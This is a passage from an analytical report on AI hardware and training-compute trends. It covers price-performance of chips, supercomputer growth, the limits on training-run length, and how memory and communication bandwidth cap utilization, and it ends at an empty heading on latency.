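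The GB300 also scores higher in this series because of its unusually high 4-bit speed, which amounts to 1.5 times as many bit-operations as its 8-bit speed. Training at 8 or 16 bits doesn't benefit from this, and there the GB300 delivers slightly less computing per dollar than its predecessor, the GB200. Repeating the fit with the GB300's 8-bit speed lowers the growth to about 40% a year, a doubling roughly every two years. This is close to the 37% trend across chips and a safer rate for forecasting training compute.

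Epoch AI also compared the GB300 with the P100 of 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so it offers about 37 times as much per dollar. Over nine years, that is again 49% a year. The GB300 delivers only about 3.6 times as much per dollar as the A100 of 2020, so roughly a tenfold gain came in the four years between the P100 and the A100, when Nvidia added tensor cores. At 8 or 16 bits, the GB300's gain over the P100 is about 25 times instead of 37.

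### Whether transistors still get cheaper

For decades, each new manufacturing process made transistors cheaper. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* puts the decline in cost per transistor during that era at 20% to 30% a year. If a new process doubles the number of transistors on a silicon wafer and raises the cost of the wafer by 40%, each transistor costs 30% less. If the cost of the wafer also doubles, the cost per transistor stays the same.

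In 2014, Zvi Or-Bach argued that the decline in transistor cost had ended with the 28-nanometre process, which TSMC brought into mass production around 2012. Or-Bach runs MonolithIC 3D, a company that works on stacking circuits in layers. At a major chip conference in 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented a supporting chart and concluded that transistor cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen".

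Press accounts of the chart disagree on whether the cost of 100 million gates has risen since 28 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that it has, while TechSpot's *Google IT hardware manager says Moore's Law has been dead* reports that it has stayed flat. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, an analysis by the consultancy Creative Strategies, describes costs as roughly flat up to TSMC's 3-nanometre generation and rising in the two processes after it.

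Manufacturers don't publish the costs that would settle the question. Or-Bach also has a commercial interest in alternatives to shrinking transistors, and Shah leads Google's work on chip packaging, a related field. Still, a stall is consistent with the slow growth in transistor density, and several sources with different interests agree that the old rate of decline has ended.

Price-performance kept improving anyway, mostly because designers got more computation out of each transistor. The GB300 has about 14 times as many transistors as the P100 for 5.5 times the price, so a dollar buys roughly 2.5 times as many. Each transistor also delivers about 14 times as many bit-operations per second. Together, these two factors account for almost all of the 37-fold gain. Both chips came after the 28-nanometre process, but the factor of 2.5 doesn't refute Or-Bach, because a chip's selling price also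 covers memory, packaging and profit.

Newer processes can be worth their cost even if transistors don't get cheaper, because they save electricity and fit more of a system on one chip, where communication is faster.

Lower profit margins could also make computing cheaper without any technical progress. In the financial year to January 2024, Nvidia had revenue of about $61 billion, production costs of $17 billion and research costs of $9 billion. If it had charged only enough to cover those costs, a dollar would have bought a little over twice as much computing. Competition can bring that gain only once, and it equals two or three years of growth at recent rates. If transistor costs stay flat, growth over a decade depends mainly on better chip designs, and designers have already used up many of the large gains.

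### Exponential or super-exponential growth

All these estimates assume exponential growth, which has a fixed doubling time. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 essay, argues that growth is super-exponential, meaning that the doubling time itself gets shorter. The essay adds an AMD graphics card that offered 21.4 TFLOP/s for $270 to Ray Kurzweil's chart of price-performance since 1900, and fits a curve by eye. The curve's doubling time in 2023 was 0.93 years and falling. An exponential trend would make computing about 10 times cheaper by 2030, while this curve would make it about 1,000 times cheaper.

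The essay's explanation is that each computing technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off, and that in the past a new technology has always taken over. An analyst who fits a trend to GPUs alone sees only one of these cycles and misses the switch to the next technology. On this view, a long history is a better guide than a precise fit to recent data.

The 1,000x figure is very rough. Seven years of doubling every 0.93 years gives about 180x, so most of the remaining growth depends on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. The author called the number approximate but did not expect less than 100x.

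Readers objected that transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms and that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The author replied that prices can fall even if chips stop getting faster. This is true, but sellers' margins and production costs limit how far prices can fall.

A former chip designer objected more directly, using a list of the cheapest computing available in different years. Starting in 1997, price-performance took six years to grow 100-fold, nine years to grow another 100-fold, and eleven years to do so again. On a super-exponential curve, those intervals should get shorter.

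Epoch AI's spending-weighted series allows a test. The table's exponential column assumes steady growth to 10x in seven years. The last column keeps the doubling time fixed at 0.93 years, so it understates the super-exponential forecast.

| Period | Actual growth | Exponential | Doubling every 0.93 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2025 | 2.5x | 2.5x | 7.8x |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2025 | 2.6x | 1.9x | 4.4x |

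Measured from early 2023, growth almost exactly matched the exponential forecast. Measured from late 2023, it was faster than that forecast but still far slower than the super-exponential one. It was faster because the period begins just before the move to Blackwell. If the GB300 is measured at 8-bit precision, growth is about 2.1x from either starting point.

The series measures average purchases, but a defender of the super-exponential curve could cite the best chips instead. Google's TPU v6e delivers about seven times as much computing per dollar as the H100 did in early 2023. That ratio doesn't measure technical progress, because it uses Google's production cost for the TPU but a price that includes Nvidia's profit for the H100.

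Graphics cards, which the author used to extend the chart, improved even less in 32-bit performance per dollar. Nvidia's RTX 4090 offered 83 TFLOP/s for $1,600 in 2022, or 52 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The RTX 5090 offered 105 TFLOP/s for $2,000 in 2025, or 53 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

A new technology could still speed up growth before 2030. But for computing to be 1,000 times cheaper by the end of 2030 than in early 2023, price-performance would have to rise another 400-fold in five years, doubling about every seven months. The replacements that readers of the essay suggested, such as optical computers and circuits that store bits in electron spin, would have to go from research to mass production in that time.

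## More chips, more money and longer runs

The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by 37% to 49% a year. Over the longer period since 2020, the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. Better value for money therefore explains only a small part of the growth. Developers got most of the rest by buying more chips and running them for longer.

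### How much of the growth is money

Epoch AI also puts the rise in the cost of training these models at 3.5x a year. Dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in cost gives the growth in FLOP per dollar:

> 5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.4x a year

Growth factors multiply, so their contributions can be compared by counting doublings. A fivefold rise is 2.3 doublings, of which 1.8 came from higher spending and 0.5, or about a fifth, came from more FLOP per dollar.

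This split is rough because Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth in compute runs from 4x to 6x. If spending grows 3.5x, FLOP per dollar could grow anywhere from 1.1x to 1.7x. The central figure of 1.4x agrees well with the growth measured from chip prices, but it also includes gains from better utilization and number formats with fewer bits.

An older Epoch AI analysis found that training costs were rising 2.4x a year, with about half going to GPUs. Training compute was growing about 4.2x a year at the time, so spending accounted for around 60% of the growth, a smaller share than in the newer analysis.

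### What the fivefold figure measures

Developers rarely publish training compute. Analysts usually estimate it from a model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run.

The growth rate of training compute depends on which models an analyst includes. In data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that compute grew 4.1x a year for all notable models since 2010. For models that ranked among the ten largest at their release, it grew 5.3x a year over the same period, but only 4.2x after 2018. Compute for language models grew 9.5x a year from mid-2017, largely because they started small and were catching up with the biggest models of other kinds. After they caught up in about 2020, compute for the largest language models grew 5.0x a year, with an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x.

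Epoch AI checked its growth rates by projecting forward from OpenAI's GPT-3 (May 2020), which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The last row of the table extends that check to Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model.

| Model | Projected at 4x a year | Projected at 5x a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
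| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 4 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |

Training compute grew about 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The first two rows are a weak test because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were among the models Epoch AI used to estimate the growth rates. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had less data, which showed growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the largest ones. Forecasts based on those two rates would differ by a factor of about 50 after five years and two months.

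### Chips, run length and chip speed

Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into physical factors, using the ten largest models at any time.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one factor. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3x a year. Utilization may have contributed a further 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had usable figures.

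More chips and longer runs together accounted for nearly three-quarters of the growth. Spending accounted for a similar share in the economic breakdown, but that share also includes some of the improvement in chip speed, because newer, faster chips cost more.

### A survey of AI supercomputers

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied the supercomputers rather than the models trained on them. They counted a system if it was on one campus, had chips suitable for training large models and, when it began operating, was at least 1% as fast as the leading system at the time.

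No public list of such machines existed. The Top500, the usual ranking of supercomputers, depends on owners to submit results, and its test takes up machine time that companies could use for AI. The test also measures 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training doesn't need.

The team therefore searched the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from the start of 2019 to March 2025. They used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites, removed duplicates, and checked the remaining 2,500 or so candidates by hand. They added machines from the Top500, from Epoch AI's records of AI models and from searches by two Chinese-language analysts. This gave them about 500 systems from 2019 onward and 225 older ones. After removing planned, doubtful and duplicate entries, they fitted trends to the 57 machines that were among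 the world's ten fastest when they started up.

| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 2.5x | 2.4x to 2.7x |
| Number of chips | 1.6x | 1.5x to 1.8x |
| Speed per chip | 1.6x | 1.5x to 1.7x |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9x | 1.8x to 2.1x |
| Power | 2.0x | 1.6x to 2.2x |
| Speed per watt | 1.34x | 1.25x to 1.43x |

Chip numbers and chip speed contributed about equally to the growth. Speed per chip grew faster in leading systems than the 1.38x a year Epoch AI found for AI chips in general, probably because their builders buy the best chips available. Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in cost gives about 1.3x a year in computing per dollar, a little below the trends measured from chip prices. The cost per chip, including its share of servers and networking, rose about 1.2x a year.

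Most of the power and cost figures are estimates. For Colossus, xAI's computer in Memphis and the leading system in March 2025, Pilz and colleagues started with 200,000 chips at 700 watts each. They multiplied this by 2.03 for the other equipment and by 1.10 for cooling and power conversion, which gives about 313 megawatts. The cost estimates are less certain. They use public chip prices and assume that every buyer got a 15% discount, and Pilz and colleagues expect the true cost to be within a factor of three of their estimate in 90% of cases.

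The survey also covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about 43% of Meta's capacity, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's machines. It includes a matching supercomputer for about half of the 25 largest training runs. Adding one very large missing machine could noticeably change a trend fitted to 57 machines.

The record holder's speed has grown less smoothly than the trend suggests. In early 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips. Colossus was 57 times as fast, growth of only about 1.9x a year. The record was just 7 times Summit's speed by June 2024, then rose another eightfold in nine months. Summit was far above the trend for its time, and scientists used it mainly for research other than training large models.

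Companies' share of total capacity in the data rose from 40% to 80% in six years. Their leading systems grew 2.7x a year, compared with 1.9x for those of governments and universities.

Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of company machines grew 3.0x a year, counting each machine's speed in its fastest format of 32, 16 or 8 bits. Run length grew 1.4x a year, and the two rates multiply to 4.2x, the same as the measured growth in training compute since 2018. Assuming 40% utilization, the largest company machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, so the size of the largest machine did not tightly limit the size of the largest run.

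### The projection to 2030 and the first check on it

Pilz and colleagues extended the trends from Colossus to 2030. The table gives some of their rounded projections.

| | March 2025, Colossus | June 2026 | June 2028 | June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 500,000 | 3 million | 20 million |
| Number of chips | 200,000 | 300,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Power | 300 MW | 600 MW | 2 GW | 9 GW |
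| Hardware cost | $7 billion | $14 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |

They thought both the chips and the money could be obtained. Two million chips would be 1% to 27% of the world's output in 2030, depending on how fast production grows. The hardware would cost $200 billion, and the building about $90 billion more. In 2025 Microsoft was already planning to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in one year, and OpenAI's Stargate project was meant to spend up to $500 billion over four years.

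Power looked harder to supply, because nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any industrial site uses today. Pilz and colleagues expected developers to respond by spreading a training run over several sites.

So far, growth has been faster than projected. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus site had the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s in May 2026, while the projection for June was 500,000. In November 2026 Epoch AI put the successor to Colossus at 1.5 million, above the projection for mid-2027. These figures are for whole data centers, which their owners may not use as single computers, so they probably overstate growth relative to the projections.

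Power requirements have also exceeded the projection. Epoch AI estimates that the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power. The trend would have implied well under a gigawatt for a machine of that speed.

### How long a training run can last

Longer training runs were the second-largest source of growth in AI training compute since 2018, and the source most likely to stop soon. Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4x a year among 38 large language models released since 2020.

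A developer who plans to finish a model by a fixed date has to choose when to buy the chips. Buying early leaves more time to use them. Buying late gets better chips for the same money. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post that disputes the argument, sets out the calculation. If computing per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, then a run of length T delivers

> compute ∝ T × e^(−g × T)

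which is highest when T = 1/g. With hardware improving at a rate of 0.281 a year, the best run lasts about three and a half years.

Better algorithms shorten the longest worthwhile training run, because a developer who starts later also needs fewer operations for the same result. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, included progress in both hardware and algorithms and concluded that runs were likely to last less than 14 to 15 months, because developers who started later would overtake anyone who ran longer.

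Epoch AI later updated the calculation and now assumes that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year and algorithms 3x a year. These are continuous rates of 0.30 and 1.10, which add up to 1.40, so the limit is 1 ÷ 1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep getting longer at the recent pace, the largest will reach that length around May 2027, though any date between August 2025 and September 2029 is plausible.

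Developers have little reason to stop at exactly the optimal 8.6 months, but a strong reason not to train for two years. By the same formula, a one-year run delivers 94% of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run, an 18-month run delivers 70%, and a two-year run delivers less than half.

A reader of *The longest training run* on LessWrong challenged the assumption of a fixed set of chips, asking why companies wouldn't just move a half-trained model to new hardware. Epoch AI has partly accepted this kind of objection. In a 2022 scenario with rising budgets, *The longest training run* put the limit on a run's length at about nine months, based on hardware progress and budgets alone. The update drops budgets, since developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run, but keeps hardware progress, because a company that buys chips today still gives up the chance to buy better ones later.

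If run length stops growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 5x to about 3.6x a year. To make up the difference, developers would have to raise growth in the number of chips from about 1.7x to 2.4x a year.

### Computing capacity in late 2026

Epoch AI tracks the largest data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements. From August 2024 to May 2026, the record for computing power at one site grew 3.3x a year, doubling every seven months. That is faster than the 2.5x a year in the supercomputer survey, but the estimate is based on ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

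Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record doubles every ten months. Comparing this with the doubling time for computing implies that computing per watt at the leading sites grows about 1.4x a year, and that the rest of the growth in computing comes from using more electricity.

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to return to the trend after that, with two sites reaching about 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more by January 2028, one of them Meta's Hyperion.

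A training run is no longer limited to a single site, though. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than one cluster could supply, so the company trained it on several (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*).

Worldwide growth is slower than growth at the largest site. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could also reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips begin to count.

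These figures cover new chips, so they don't directly give the growth of the total in use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put that growth at 2.6x in the year to November 2026. For Nvidia's chips alone, Epoch AI found average growth of 2.3x a year since 2019.

The largest training run can grow faster than world capacity only by taking a larger share of it. If training compute rises 5x a year, the computing speed behind it has to rise 3.6x a year, after allowing for longer runs. The world's supply grows 2.5x a year, so the largest run's share has to rise about 1.4x a year. There is still room for that, because a cluster of 200,000 H100s is only 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

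#### What the leading developers have

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total computing capacity over time, measured in electrical power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to a rise from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 17-fold in two years. Power rose 9.5-fold, so more efficient chips contributed only a factor of 1.8.

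| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These totals include the chips that serve users. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and R&D. R&D had a larger share in 2024, so OpenAI's R&D compute grew more slowly than its total compute.

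A developer's research capacity is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A developer can therefore make its largest run much bigger by running fewer experiments, without buying more chips. It can also double its chips and use the new ones for experiments, which leaves the largest run the same size.

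OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI projects that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centers, will exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding at the same rate. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

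### What nobody outside the companies knows

The largest training run with a published estimate is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilization, 200,000 H100s could do that much 16-bit arithmetic in about 73 days. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from there would put the largest run of November 2026 at 3 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for one run, it could do that much computation in about three months. But the closed models of 2026 have no published estimates, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the trend has continued.

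The best model is also not always the one with the most training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5 a few months earlier.

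Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then refine its behaviour on narrower tasks, which is called post-training. Until 2024, most language models got about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for teaching models to reason step by step made extra post-training far more useful.

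As a rough illustration, suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training could give the same performance after $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more high-quality training data and more time. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic, whose models were better at writing code, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

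This figure covers only the final run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Analysts can also disagree about whether a model's total should include the compute of a larger model used to write its training data.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary because developers were increasing post-training so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of total training compute. Further growth would then require larger runs again. In September 2025, it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later but published no figure that could test the prediction.

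## Where memory and communication limit total throughput

At 40% utilization, a cluster of 200,000 chips does the work of 80,000 chips running at peak speed. Well-tuned training runs typically reach only 35% to 50% of peak FLOP/s, largely because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If these delays grow as clusters get larger, a forecast that multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and a fixed utilization will be too high.

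### Memory bandwidth and the roofline model

An AI chip keeps most of its data in separate memory chips next to the processor. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between the two. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves. Together they limit the chip's usable speed:

> usable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

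Engineers call this the roofline model, because its graph slopes upward and then runs flat, like a roof.

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) use Nvidia's H100 as an example. The chip has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. Dividing the two gives about 600 operations per byte, so a program with a lower arithmetic intensity can't reach the chip's peak speed.

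Multiplying two n by n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes a third, which moves 3n² bytes if each number takes one byte. The arithmetic intensity is therefore 2n/3 operations per byte, and it reaches the H100's threshold when n is about 896.

| Multiplication on an H100, 8-bit numbers | Operations per byte | Usable speed (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
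| One row by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 2 | 7 | 0.3% |
| Two 256 × 256 matrices | 171 | 572 | 29% |
| Two 896 × 896 matrices | 597 | 2,000 | 100% |
| Two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices | 2,731 | 2,000 | 100% |

The table assumes that all the data comes from main memory. Training mostly involves large matrices, so it can run close to the chip's peak arithmetic rate, the flat part of the roof. The first row resembles a chatbot replying to one user. The chatbot produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's numbers from memory again for each token. Serving many users together lets the chip use each number several times per read.

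The same calculation applies to the links between chips, which are much slower than memory. In the servers that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph studied, an H100 could receive data from other servers at about 50 gigabytes per second, 1/67 of its memory bandwidth.

### The gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth

Epoch AI's 2023 hardware study found that the memory bandwidth of AI chips doubled every 4.1 years, while their arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years. At those rates, bandwidth grows 5.4x in ten years and arithmetic speed grows 20x. To keep a chip busy at the end of the decade, a program would need to do nearly four times as many operations per byte moved to or from memory as at the start. People in the field call this gap the memory wall.

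Nvidia's recent chips don't follow that pattern. The table uses the company's specifications for 16-bit numbers. The last column gives the arithmetic intensity a program needs to reach peak speed.

| Chip | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.9 | 139 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 1.56 | 200 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
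| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | about 22 | 182 |

The threshold doubled from the V100 to the H100 but has since fallen below the A100's. Nvidia lowered it by using more and faster memory, which is expensive. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by May 2026 memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips.

Some designers avoid the problem by putting the memory on the processor chip. Groq's LPU can move data at 150 terabytes per second this way, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so each chip can hold only a small part of a large model.

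### Constantin's projection

In 2023, Sarah Constantin argued in the magazine Asterisk that memory could stop the growth of training compute almost entirely. She broke training compute into its physical factors and thought one of them, training time, could not grow much because the largest models already took months to train.

Constantin first considered how a GPU's peak speed would change if transistors stopped shrinking around 2030. In a scenario she called moderately likely, manufacturers would stack circuits in layers, and peak speed would rise 100,000-fold by 2040. In a pessimistic scenario, it would rise 100-fold by 2030 and then stop rising.

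Constantin argued that memory would prevent developers from making up for slower chips by buying more of them. Over the previous 20 years, peak arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold and memory bandwidth only 30-fold. The best utilization on Nvidia's A100 was about 60%. She attributed the remaining 40%, about two and a half months of a six-month run, to moving data.

She then assumed that developers would never let this time more than double, and concluded that bandwidth would limit growth in training compute to 3x by 2030 and 17x by 2040. She compared the 2030 figure with 128x under Moore's law and 631x if the recent trend in AI training continued. She wrote that GPT-5 would arrive in 2040 if memory were the limit.

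#### Checking the arithmetic

Bandwidth growth of 30x in 20 years is 18.5% a year, or a doubling every 4.1 years, the same as in Epoch AI's data. At that rate, bandwidth grows 3.3x in seven years and 18x in 17 years. Constantin's limits therefore roughly match the projected growth in bandwidth alone. They leave out the doubling of data-transfer time that she allowed, which would raise them to about 6.6x by 2030 and 36x by 2040.

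The 128x for Moore's law equals one doubling a year for seven years. But according to the article, GPU speed doubles about every two years, which gives only 11x by 2030. Both scenarios for peak speed also imply about one doubling a year.

The 631x figure for AI training is equivalent to growth of 2.5x a year. The article also says the training compute of leading models grew by about eight orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023, or 5.3x a year. At that rate, it would grow more than 100,000-fold by 2030. Constantin noted that growth seemed to have slowed for the largest models, which may explain the lower rate of 2.5x.

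#### How the projection fared

By Epoch AI's estimates, training compute grew about 25-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Grok 4 (July 2025), passing the limit for 2040 about 15 years early. The projection is still too low with the extra doubling, since 25x is nearly four times the corrected limit for 2030. Growth would fit within the original 3x limit only if the estimate for Grok 4 were eight times too high.

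The two faster trends were also too slow. Over the same 28 months, doubling every year gives 5x, and growing 2.5x a year gives 8.5x.

Constantin's main mistake was to treat the bandwidth of one chip as a limit on the whole cluster. Each AI chip has its own memory, so ten times as many chips have ten times the total bandwidth. Constantin assumed that the size of the job fixed the time spent on memory transfers, but dividing the model among the chips shortens that time because each chip reads only its own part.

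Total memory bandwidth has kept up with total computing capacity. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* cites an Epoch AI chart in which the memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped grew 4.1x a year. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* reports that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. The two figures may cover slightly different periods, but there is no sign that bandwidth grew more slowly.

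Constantin also assumed that memory traffic grows in step with arithmetic, but it can grow more slowly. Multiplying two square matrices of twice the width and height takes eight times the arithmetic but moves only four times the data, so larger models can have a higher arithmetic intensity. Training on more text requires more reads from memory, but the chips process many tokens each time they read the model.

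Constantin listed several reasons why her limit might be too low. Stacked memory could supply more bandwidth, though at the time it cost about $120 per gigabyte, compared with $3 for ordinary memory, and heat made tall stacks difficult. Better software could also reduce memory traffic. FlashAttention, for example, had tripled the training speed of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, although she thought this was an unusually favourable case. If such improvements loosened the limit tenfold or more, she expected training compute to grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030, which is still possible.

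### Steps that have to run in order

Buying more chips adds bandwidth, but training steps still have to run one after another, which sets a minimum running time, as in Amdahl's law. The work inside each step also has an order, because each layer of a neural network needs the output of the layer before it. After a batch of text has passed forward through all the layers, the calculation of how to adjust the model passes back through them.

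Larger batches reduce the number of steps only up to a point, because each step estimates how to improve the model from a sample of text. A larger sample gives a better estimate, but once the estimate is good, adding more text changes it very little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

> progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

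The noise scale measures how much the estimate varies from one sample to another. If the batch is a tenth of the noise scale, a step makes 9% of the maximum progress. Doubling the batch raises that to 17%, so the run needs a little over half as many steps. If the batch already equals the noise scale, doubling it raises progress from 50% to 67%, and most of the extra computing is wasted. The critical batch size is the size at which returns start to fall quickly.

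The critical batch size rises as a model gets better, because its remaining errors are harder to detect in a small sample. Nobody knows exactly how fast it rises, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combine this reasoning with a standard scaling law for language models to estimate that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. At that rate, a run with 100 times the compute could use batches only 2.2 times as large. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported growth close to the cube root, which would allow batches 4.6 times as large, but it trained many of its models on more text than the scaling law recommends.

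### The limits that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a three-month training run could get before data movement slowed it down. They represented a model as a stack of blocks, each with two large matrix multiplications, since these account for most of the arithmetic in current language models. Developers can divide this work among chips in four ways:

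- **Data parallelism.** Groups of chips hold copies of the model and process different parts of the batch. After each step, they have to combine their adjustments.
- **Tensor parallelism.** The chips divide each matrix and exchange partial results after the multiplications. This requires the most communication.
- **Pipeline parallelism.** Different chips hold different layers and pass results along. Chips that hold later layers stand idle until the first results arrive.
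- **Expert parallelism.** Some models send each token through only one of several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and the developer can put these on different chips.

Each method becomes less efficient the more a developer relies on it. In a simple pipeline with eight stages, for example, cutting the batch into 32 pieces instead of eight reduces the chips' idle time from 47% to 18%. But smaller pieces mean smaller matrices, which lowers arithmetic intensity. Newer schedules can remove the idle time, though they still need many pieces. For very large clusters, the most efficient plan usually combines all the methods.

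#### Where utilization falls

The central problem is that the number of chips has to grow faster than the work in each step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph follow a common rule of training a model on 20 tokens per parameter (a number that training adjusts). A model with ten times the parameters therefore trains on ten times the text and needs 100 times the compute. To finish in the same three months, the developer needs 100 times as many chips.

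But if the batch size stays the same, each step contains only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip gets a tenth as much work per step, in smaller pieces. Eventually, moving the data for each piece takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulation that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run among a given number of chips. For models that don't use mixture-of-experts, the table shows how large a run can get before utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

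| Hardware | Training compute at which utilization falls (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 |
| H100, all delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 |
| H100, fast links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| H100, fast links and delays cut tenfold | 5 × 10^31 |
| H100, unlimited network bandwidth and delays cut tenfold | 9 × 10^31 |

The H100 reaches its limit slightly earlier than the older A100 because Nvidia increased arithmetic speed more than network bandwidth between servers. For mixture-of-experts models, the limit on H100s is 7 × 10^28 FLOP.

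Utilization falls gradually from this point. Adding chips still increases throughput, but each new chip contributes less than the last, so a forecast that assumes 40% utilization throughout would begin to overestimate training compute.

#### The latency limit

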